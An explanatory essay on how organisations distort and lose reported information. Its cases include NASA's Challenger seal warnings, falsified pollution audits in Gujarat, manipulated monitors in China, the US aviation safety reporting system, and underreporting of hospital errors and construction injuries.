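A project manager's report often passes through several more managers before it reaches the top. The economists Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), argued that small distortions accumulate along the way. Every official has to shorten what he receives, because his superior cannot read everything. He has some choice about what to cut, and tends to keep what will please his superior or reflect well on himself.

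If six managers in turn each withhold only 10% of the bad news they receive, about 53% of the original bad news (0.9⁶) reaches the top. If the staff began with equal amounts of good and bad news, and all the good news gets through, the chief executive will hear almost twice as much good news as bad.

This calculation assumes that every manager is equally likely to drop any item, whatever the managers below him did. If all six object to the same tenth of the news, such as complaints about a favoured supplier, the first will remove it and the other 90% will reach the top. The loss could also be greater than the calculated figure, because a problem may become more embarrassing as it rises, when each manager must also explain why he had not solved it.

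Channels that bypass the hierarchy can recover much of the bad news it loses. Suppose half of the bad news also reaches the chief executive through site visits or direct calls from engineers, and the two routes fail independently. The share that gets through by at least one route rises from 53% to about 77%. Removing three of the six layers instead would raise it to 73%. Downs recommended both methods, and noted that experienced superiors also correct for the slant they expect. A superior can infer from such a correction that there is more trouble than he has heard about, but not where it is.

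The chance that a manager passes something on may itself depend on how many layers the hierarchy has. Economic theory predicts that managers with more superiors will pass on more ideas, because someone else can catch a bad one. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, found instances of the reverse in about 10,000 assessments of proposals at a large consumer goods company. Middle managers passed on less where the hierarchy above them was steeper. In the accompanying experiments, people held ideas back mainly when they expected to have little control over the outcome, and fear of criticism played only a minor part. Fear could matter more for admissions of failure than for ideas, but the result suggests that some news stops on its way up because people think passing it on is pointless.

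Superiors may not realise how little criticism reaches them. *Critical upward feedback in organisations* (Tourish and Robson, 2003) surveyed 146 staff at a health care organisation and found that critical feedback to senior managers was mostly absent, and that the feedback they did receive was often inaccurately positive. The managers were unaware of this.

Bad news can also reach the top without having any effect. In 2013 the US government launched HealthCare.gov, a website for buying health insurance, and it barely worked for its first weeks. According to some lawmakers, officials were still telling Congress in September that the project was on track. But a consulting firm had warned of many of the problems in March, and some senior White House officials had heard its findings in April. MIT Sloan Management Review describes several other projects in which powerful executives carried on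 after staff told them about serious problems.

### The damaged seals on the Space Shuttle

NASA, the US space agency, had both problems before it lost the Space Shuttle Challenger. Bad news grew milder as it passed up the hierarchy, and warnings had no effect. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep the gas in, with the second as a backup.

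A presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the history of the seals in its 1986 report. Gas first damaged one of them in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, although the design did not allow for any damage. Tests later showed that the joint could open so far under pressure that the second ring might not seal. In December 1982 NASA therefore moved the joint from Criticality 1R, the class for vital parts with a backup, to Criticality 1, for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The programme's rules required a backup, so the joint needed a waiver, which headquarters approved in March 1983. Many engineers and managers continued to treat the second ring as a backup.

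After a flight in early 1984 returned with more damage, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with a cut 0.095 inches deep still sealed. Thiokol recommended continuing to fly and accepting some erosion, and NASA agreed. Each damaged ring was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and the calculation made further near misses look normal to the engineers.

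During the coldest shuttle launch so far, in January 1985, soot got past the first O-ring in two booster joints. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made such leaks more likely but that the risk was acceptable. This account got shorter as it moved up through the reviews for the next flight. Headquarters received a brief entry that justified the risk partly by citing a backup ring, even though NASA no longer classified the joint as having a backup.

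That April, the first of two rings in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, never sealed, and gas damaged the second. Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until engineers solved the problem or someone formally waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The commission found that the senior officials responsible for the shuttle programme did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

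But in August 1985, staff from Thiokol and Marshall had given officials at headquarters a detailed history of the damage. The staff called the lack of a good second seal in the main joints the most critical concern, but still concluded that the shuttle was safe to fly. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require action before the next flight. A House committee that reviewed the commission's work later in 1986 blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication.

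### Odds of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found a wider gap between engineers and managers over how likely NASA was to lose a shuttle. In an appendix to the report, he wrote that estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

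Engineers did not all agree, however. An independent engineer advising NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was a reasonable estimate of the failure rate for the main engines alone. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, and those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

Feynman objected to treating earlier successes as proof of safety. Challenger was lost after 24 safe shuttle flights, and a short calculation shows that those flights gave little evidence of how safe the shuttle was.

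| Assumed chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.025% |

Even if the engineers' estimate of the risk was right, the shuttle would probably have flown without a loss until Challenger, so its record was only weak evidence for the managers' estimate. The loss of Challenger was far stronger evidence for the engineers' estimate, which made it almost 900 times as likely as the managers' did. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

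Feynman offered two possible explanations for the managers' figure and did not claim to know which was true. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success so that it would keep funding the agency, which would be distortion for the institution's benefit. Or they may have believed the figure, which would be an honest error that arose because information was lost between engineers and managers who hardly communicated.

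### Schedule pressure or accepted risk

The same two explanations recur in the argument over why NASA launched Challenger in freezing weather. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone that NASA wait until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature at the coldest previous launch. George Hardy of Marshall said that the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break, during which Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol approved the launch despite engineers' objections.

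The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, in order to accommodate a major customer. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986. Thiokol was negotiating its next contract while NASA considered a second supplier. The commission also criticised Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. Mulloy and a colleague told Marshall's director about the evening's dispute, but nobody told the senior officials who made the final decision to launch.

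In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the safety rules, though she had begun her research expecting to find that they had broken them to meet the schedule. Waivers were a routine procedure, and after each flight that showed damage, the engineers themselves analysed it and recommended flying again. Each decision made the next one easier, because it turned an unexpected fault into a known and accepted one. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that even the failure to tell senior officials about the telephone call was consistent with NASA's practice, because Thiokol and Marshall had settled the matter at their own level.

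For the years before 1986, the documents support Vaughan's account. Thiokol's engineers recommended in writing that the damage be accepted, and NASA headquarters was briefed on the problem in August 1985. Managers who cared only about the schedule would have had little reason to arrange that briefing. NASA's managers had also postponed other flights over technical faults and delayed Challenger's last one several times. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company in July 1985 that it could lose a flight and its crew unless it gave the seals top priority. But he was asking for a team to fix the joint, and the flights continued while the team worked.

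The engineers' argument on the last evening also suggests honest error. They showed a leak at 53°F and another at 75°F, which made the effect of cold look doubtful. Nobody plotted the flights without damage beside the damaged ones. When the commission did, it found damage on all four flights with seals at 63°F (17°C) or below, and on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included the four coldest. The commission chose that comparison after the accident, so these odds somewhat overstate the evidence. Still, both sides had access to the data, and a chart of all the flights would have helped the engineers.

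Schedule and commercial pressure explain the final evening better. The engineers had no new evidence that cold was safe, and most of them had not changed their minds. Thiokol's managers changed the recommendation after their customer had attacked it, and Mason, in his remark about hats, asked Lund to judge by a different standard. Several participants testified that they had felt obliged to prove the launch unsafe, whereas earlier reviews had required them to prove that a launch was safe. Vaughan replies that Marshall routinely challenged engineers to support their claims with numbers, and that the written case for this claim was unusually weak. That may explain the tone of the questions, but not why managers treated a lack of data as a reason to launch.

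Vaughan's account and the commission's are partly compatible, because pressure to keep flying could influence what engineers regarded as acceptable long before anyone had to overrule them. She thought the schedule had shaped NASA's culture in this way. Neither account establishes that a particular manager approved the launch to protect his career. Thiokol's managers had a commercial reason to please NASA, but that was the company's interest, even if their own prospects depended on it.

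The evidence about careers is clearer for the period after the accident. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the approval. He and Boisjoly told the commission about the objections, and Thiokol then took away much of their responsibility. It restored McDonald's only after members of the commission and Congress protested. This gave anyone at Thiokol a reason to hesitate before contradicting the company, though it cannot explain what the two men's colleagues had done in January.

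## Pollution reports in Gujarat and China before and after the incentives changed

Factory pollution is easier to check than the shuttle's true risk, which nobody could measure before Challenger was lost. A second inspector can return to the same chimney or drain a few days later and repeat the reading. Researchers used independent measurements to test official pollution reports in the Indian state of Gujarat and in China under old and new incentives.

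### Auditors whom the factories chose and paid

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by ordering third-party environmental audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie funds evaluations of public policy, including the experiment described below. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

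Auditors reported to the regulator, but their income came from the factories they audited. An auditor could expect more customers by being lenient and risked losing them by being strict. This commercial motive differs from a career concern because the auditor gained by pleasing the factory, not the regulator that acted on the report.

Under the court's safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could serve a factory for only three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates if they filed false reports. But prices suggested that many of them never took all the readings. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. The regulator distrusted the reports and did little with them, and manufacturers cited this as a reason to abolish the audits. In 2010 the High Court kept the audits and ordered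 the regulator not to let the data "collect dust in the archives of the office" (quoted in Pande 2016, a Harvard teaching case).

### An experiment with 473 factories

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the regulator, which they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, which had four parts.

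- Random assignment: the researchers picked each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- Central payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
- Repeat measurements: staff from engineering colleges returned without warning to check a random 20% of readings, typically within two weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
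- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. In these measurements, 56% of readings were within the legal limits. The share reported by the auditors was 29 percentage points higher, so more than a quarter of their readings falsely showed compliance.

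| Comparison of auditors' reports with repeat measurements | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess share of auditors' readings within the limit, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Excess share of auditors' readings just below the limit, all pollutants | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Airborne particles: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: repeat measurements just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

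"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. If reports had clustered there because factories cleaned up only as far as the law required, or because the regulator had set a limit that most of them could barely meet, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too. Under the old system, 59% of the repeat measurements of airborne particles exceeded the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings.

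The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so auditors had overstated the pollution from some of the cleanest factories. Wanting to please clients does not explain this. The researchers suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

The same auditors reported differently under the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself across the two years and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new system. Honest error and shared assumptions cannot easily explain this gap, because auditors would have brought the same skills and beliefs to every factory. When the researchers compared each firm's reports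 with the repeat measurements, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

About 30% of factories filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been the most likely not to file. But the share was similar under both systems, and adjusting for the characteristics of the missing factories hardly changed the results on compliance.

### The effect on emissions

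About six months after the last audit visits, surveyors measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few very dirty factories under the old system accounted for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

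The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from accurate reports, made most of the reductions. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Better reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

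### Which parts of the package mattered

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it cannot separate their effects. The researchers argue that each supports the others. A factory that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if somebody else pays the fee. An auditor with a guaranteed fee can still take a bribe if nobody checks his figures. If repeat measurements were the only change, auditors who wanted more work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. In terms of Latham's model, the three changes together reduced the gain from a false report and made verification more likely, which may be why a 20% chance of a check was enough to have a large effect.

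Pay for accuracy began a year later, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at factories under the new system declined during the first year, probably because the factories were getting cleaner. When the bonuses started, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to factories under the old system. The timing suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate. But the researchers had also used first-year readings to show auditors how they would score accuracy, and that feedback could have contributed.

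Weaker evidence suggests that repeat measurements had an effect of their own. After the colleges first checked readings at factories under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading checked at one of these factories became more accurate at others under that system. Higher pay cannot have worked simply by giving audit firms more money for measurements, since a firm could have spent that money at all its factories.

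### Whether the reform lasted

The regulator's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent and took effect only in January 2015. 3ie found that the regulator then assigned auditors at random and set their fees, but by 2019 had not introduced repeat measurements at the factories. Its officials reviewed the reports themselves. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie thought a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the omission. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but did not adopt them.

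Random assignment of auditors continued at least into the next decade. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces the regulator's announcement that it would assign auditors for 2020–21 "through randomization".

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later reviewed audit reports on 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter in its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, notes that the auditors' air readings did not match data from the regulator's inspections and continuous monitors. It doesn't give the size or direction of the mismatch. The mismatch doesn't establish that auditors had gone back to false reporting, because emissions vary from day to day and the units included power stations and refineries, unlike the smaller factories in the experiment. Prompt repeat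 measurements could have helped to find the cause.

The audit reports were not public, so outsiders could not make the comparison, and the regulator was short of staff to do it. According to CAG, the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts in 2018, although the number of industries it supervised had grown several times over since 2008. The parts of the reform that survived were those the regulator could run from an office. Without new repeat measurements, nobody can say how much of the gain in accuracy lasted.

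The national rules on environmental audits that India adopted in 2025 provide for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. They also bar auditors from having other financial ties to the industries they audit. But as Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out, the rules don't address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid, and leave fees to any guidelines the central government may issue.

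### China's automatic monitors

In China, city governments reported on pollution to a central government that controlled their leaders' careers. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) says that the central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental objectives since 2005. Leaders also had to deliver economic growth, and closing a dirty factory could reduce pollution but hurt growth. They could avoid this choice by under-reporting the factory's pollution. This differs from pandering, because a leader gained from low figures even if the central government expected high ones.

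From around 2008 to 2012, Chinese cities reported how many "blue sky days" they had. Ghanem and Zhang (2014) found signs of manipulation: readings bunched at the cutoff for such a day, much as auditors' readings in Gujarat bunched below the limit. The central government then had automatic stations built across the country that sent their readings directly to it and to the public. *E vs G* explains that continuous transmission stopped local authorities from reporting only the cleaner days or hours.

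Cities automated their monitoring on different dates, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares readings from just before and just after each switch. Changing the equipment would not change the air, so a sudden jump would suggest that the earlier figures had been wrong. In 654 comparisons, reported concentrations of PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) rose by 35% on average and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low.

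Satellite measurements of particles in the air did not jump at the switch to the new instruments, so a real increase in pollution cannot explain the change in reported levels. The satellite data cannot rule out that the new instruments read higher than the old ones. But such a difference would probably have appeared in most cities, and the researchers found signs of under-reporting in only 33 of the 74 cities they examined individually.

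In a 2020 working paper, Greenstone, He and colleagues also found that under-reporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities. Leaders there may have found the targets harder to meet, but poorer cities may also have had worse equipment or less skilled staff. The comparison does not show whether leaders who stood to gain a promotion under-reported more than others.

The false figures also misled the public. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, which suggests that residents had bought too little protection while the official readings were low.

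### Contracts for the firms that ran the monitors

City governments still operated the automatic stations, and some officials lowered the readings by spraying water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. Both methods cleaned the air that reached the instruments without reducing pollution in the rest of the city.

In 2016 the central government therefore handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms. It chose the firms by tender, paid them itself and gave each of them cities in several provinces, so that none would depend on local officials. Like Gujarat's reform, this arrangement used central payment and outside assignment. But the firms also sold environmental monitoring equipment, and nothing stopped a city from buying it from the firm that ran its stations.

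Fisman and colleagues found that after the reform, the chance that a city had given a contract to its own monitoring firm rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such contracts, the stations' pollution readings fell, but satellite measurements did not change. The researchers roughly estimate that collusion in these cities undid between 65% and 130% of any improvement from the outsourcing.

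The increase in contracts came only from cities whose leaders were 57 or younger. Senior officials retire at 60 and must be able to serve at least three years in a new post, so those aged 58 or over when promotions are decided can no longer rise. A firm with staff already in a city might win more business there for innocent reasons, but this is a less likely explanation because the same advantage would have helped firms in cities with older leaders. The age pattern is unusually direct evidence that career incentives affected the contracts, though only the satellite comparison connects those contracts to false readings.

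Once a city had a contract with its monitoring firm, officials also took less action over air pollution against factories within 15 kilometres of a station than against those 30 to 45 kilometres away. They increased action against the more distant factories, which tended to be smaller and cleaner. Officials trying to improve the readings honestly would have concentrated on factories near the stations. Enforcement over noise and water pollution did not change in this way, so officials had not simply become more lenient about all pollution near the stations.

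Fisman and colleagues' working paper covers the first round of monitoring contracts, from 2016 to 2018. Cities chose when to sign, so the timing was not random. The researchers think this makes their estimates too low, because firms may have reduced the readings before signing, hoping to win business.

### Reports on things nobody can measure again

Cheap independent measurements exposed false reports in both countries. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reforms cost $1,300 per factory, including spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300. The measurements also had to stay independent, but China's private monitors lost some of their independence within three years, and the Gujarat researchers warned that the colleges might eventually collude with auditors too. Satellites are much less precise than ground stations, but they were useful in China because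 cities could not use contracts to influence their readings. IGC's *Empowering environmental governance with satellite data* describes a project that uses satellites to fill gaps in monitoring, particularly in poorer countries.

Many reports concern things that nobody can measure a second time. An investigator cannot rerun the telephone call on the night before Challenger's launch, and nobody could have counted the Viet Cong directly in 1967. A second team could have re-read a random sample of the captured documents to check whether the first team had used them fairly, but this would not have shown whether the documents were accurate or whether the first team had left others out of the file.

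A regulator could randomly assign investigators and pay them centrally in almost any outside review, including third-party investigations at AI companies, because neither step requires measurement. This would remove an investigator's reason to please the organisation under review. But it would not prevent careless work, and the Gujarat experiment doesn't show how well these two steps work without repeat measurements.

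Paying for accuracy is the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to apply elsewhere. The auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, so a large gap between their readings usually meant a bad report. But two honest intelligence analysts can read the same evidence about a government's intentions and disagree. Paying them to agree with a second reader would encourage them to write what they expect that reader to think, as Prendergast's "yes men" do with their managers.

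## How pilots, hospital staff and construction firms report errors and injuries

A pilot flying alone who descends too early, notices and climbs again may be the only person who ever knows about the mistake. A failing software project, by contrast, becomes obvious when it launches, whatever its manager has reported. Nor can an inspector repeat the pilot's observation, the way the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. The pilot will probably escape punishment if he stays silent, but may lose his licence or his job if he reports the error. To hear about such mistakes, a regulator or employer has to make admitting them less risky.

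### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots about the near miss, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

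The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA to run it. The FAA realised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, by the pilots' association AOPA. NASA understood aviation but had no power over pilots or airlines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting in nine industries and gives another reason not to have a regulator run such a programme: the regulator may prefer not to collect reports that could make it look bad.

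The Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the rules, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how it handles reports.

1. A pilot, controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report, online or by post. A strip at the top of the form identifies the sender.
2. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen the report within five working days.
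3. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA. It passes reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. These reports keep their names.
4. If any other report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and alerts whoever can fix the problem.
5. An analyst may telephone the sender to clarify details.
6. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the sender as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
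7. Analysts code selected reports for a public database, and NASA destroys the originals. FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share of reports that enter the database at less than 20%.

According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

### Limited immunity and the careless pilot

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It can still act if it learns of a violation in another way, for example from a controller. It may then record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

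- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- he can prove that he sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he should have become aware of it.

The stamped strip supplies that proof, so a report works like insurance. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a one in ten chance that the FAA will discover his mistake and suspend him for 60 days. If he stays silent, he loses six days of flying on average. If he reports the mistake and meets the other conditions, he loses none. The chance of verification, which discourages false reports in Latham's model, here encourages people to report mistakes they could have kept to themselves.

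Critics can object that this immunity shields careless people. Defenders usually reply that it doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations, and *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a NASA publication, treats such exclusions as usually necessary in a voluntary system. But carelessness is usually inadvertent, so the other conditions do more to limit a careless pilot's protection. He loses it if he causes an accident or proves incompetent, and once the FAA has recorded a violation, he cannot avoid a penalty for another one within five years.

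The FAA also gives up less than it seems to, because it waives penalties only for violations it discovers by other means, and it hears about many that it would never have discovered. One drawback is that a pilot could report ten careless mistakes that the FAA never noticed, and nobody would see that all ten came from the same person, because NASA keeps no names.

Immunity also doesn't make the reports accurate. A pilot can blame a confusing chart for an error that was mostly his own fault, and once NASA has destroyed the original report, no investigator can question him about it.

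### What the reports cannot measure

By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports. It received about 400 a month in the system's early days, and said it now generally received more than 10,000. In February 2026 it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots.

The number of reports has grown more than 20-fold since then, but flying has not become that much more dangerous. The number depends on how many people fly, how many know about the system and how easy it is to use, as well as on how often things go wrong. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and had almost returned to their 2019 level by 2023.

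These reports cannot show how often any type of error occurs, because nobody knows what share of errors goes unreported, and that share probably varies by type. A pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to write to NASA than one who noticed a faded sign. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), a review of a separate NASA survey, explains that valid conclusions about a whole population require probability sampling, in which chance determines who is asked.

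A single report can still reveal a hazard. In 2023 NASA issued an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

It is much harder to establish whether the system has reduced accidents. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The system covers the whole country, so researchers have no similar group of American pilots outside it to compare, and aircraft and training have also changed since 1976. Wei and Heim credit the system with uncovering information that was unavailable elsewhere, which is a weaker claim than saying it prevented crashes. They also cite a measured effect from a very different system. Laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%,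 possibly because companies feared the consequences of unsafe practices.

The aviation model has also been hard to copy. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

### Medication errors in eight hospital units

The Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer mistakes with drugs, but found that their error rates were higher, according to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

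Edmondson's study covered eight units, chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. Detected error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Edmondson also sent a survey to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. A unit's detected error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with how well staff thought the nurse manager coached them, and of 0.76 with how well they thought the unit performed.

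Edmondson proposed that staff in well-led units were more willing to report errors. To check this, a second researcher observed and interviewed staff in each of the eight units, then ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This researcher had seen neither the error rates nor the survey. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. The nurse manager of the most open unit considered it essential not to punish people for errors. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

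How investigators learned of each error also supports her explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for those that chart reviews also found. If the better-led units had really made more errors, the charts should have shown a stronger link.

But the study covered only eight units, so the result for coaching is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from just above zero to about 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Staff members' stated willingness to report errors was not significantly related to the error rates. Edmondson accepted that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors someone detected, so the study doesn't show that open units were safer.

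It also does not show that nurses who kept quiet were protecting their careers rather than avoiding a humiliating conversation. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* comes closer to measuring career concerns. Failure to report accidental contact with patients' blood and other fluids was 30% more common among nurses without permanent jobs, who may have had more to fear from a manager's displeasure. But it was 56% more common among nurses who did not properly know the reporting procedure, an explanation unrelated to career concerns. Legal caution also discourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

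### Why a rising count can be good news

The number of reported errors is the number of errors multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a hospital ward gets a new manager who improves its procedures and stops blaming staff for mistakes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 80 |
| Share that staff report | 20% | 50% |
| Errors reported | 20 | 40 |

The ward has become a fifth safer, but its reported errors have doubled. A hospital director who sees only the reported errors might punish the manager despite the improvement, and other managers would learn to report fewer errors.

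The director could estimate the true figures by having outsiders review a random sample of charts. If they find 20 errors from the first period and staff had reported four of them, the reporting rate was about 20%, so the 20 errors staff reported in that period imply about 100 in all. If staff had reported ten of the 20 errors found from the second period, the 40 they reported in that period imply about 80. Staff are probably least likely to report errors that leave no trace in a chart, which would make both estimates too low.

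An easier way to judge whether a rise in reports means more errors or more reporting is to look at how severe the errors are. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Staff can hide a harmless error more easily than a serious injury. If reports of harmless errors rise while serious injuries do not, staff are probably reporting more of what happens. If both rise, the ward may be getting more dangerous.

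### Injuries missing from construction firms' logs

American employers have to keep a log of work injuries for the safety regulator. Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) compared construction firms' logs with medical insurance claims, which the firms' record-keepers did not control. They also surveyed workers about each firm's safety climate, or how seriously workers thought it took safety. According to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a Korean study that reviews earlier research, firms with a poor safety climate had left out 81% of the injuries that belonged in the logs, compared with 47% at firms with a good one.

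At those rates, a regulator or client comparing firms' logs could mistake the less safe firm for the safer one. A firm with a good climate would record 53 of 100 injuries, while a firm with a poor climate would record only 38 of 200.

Workers may hide injuries from employers who control their jobs, and firms may hide them from regulators and clients. Both can also fail to report injuries for innocent reasons, such as confusion about which ones count. ENR's *Construction Injuries Still Are Under-Reported* describes a survey of 135 plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, of whom 27% had failed to report an injury at some point. Most of those said the injury was too small to report.

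The clearest evidence of career concerns comes from the US Army, not construction. In research cited in the Korean study, soldiers did not report 49% of their injuries to medical staff. One of the most common reasons they gave was fear that an injury might harm their future careers.

### Bonuses for periods without injuries

Some firms pay workers or supervisors a bonus if nobody reports an injury for a set period. Suppose each member of a ten-person crew will receive $500 at the end of a quarter without a reported injury. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $500 and costs his colleagues a total of $4,500. The crew receives the same bonus whether it avoids injuries or hides them, and the employer sees the same clean record in both cases.

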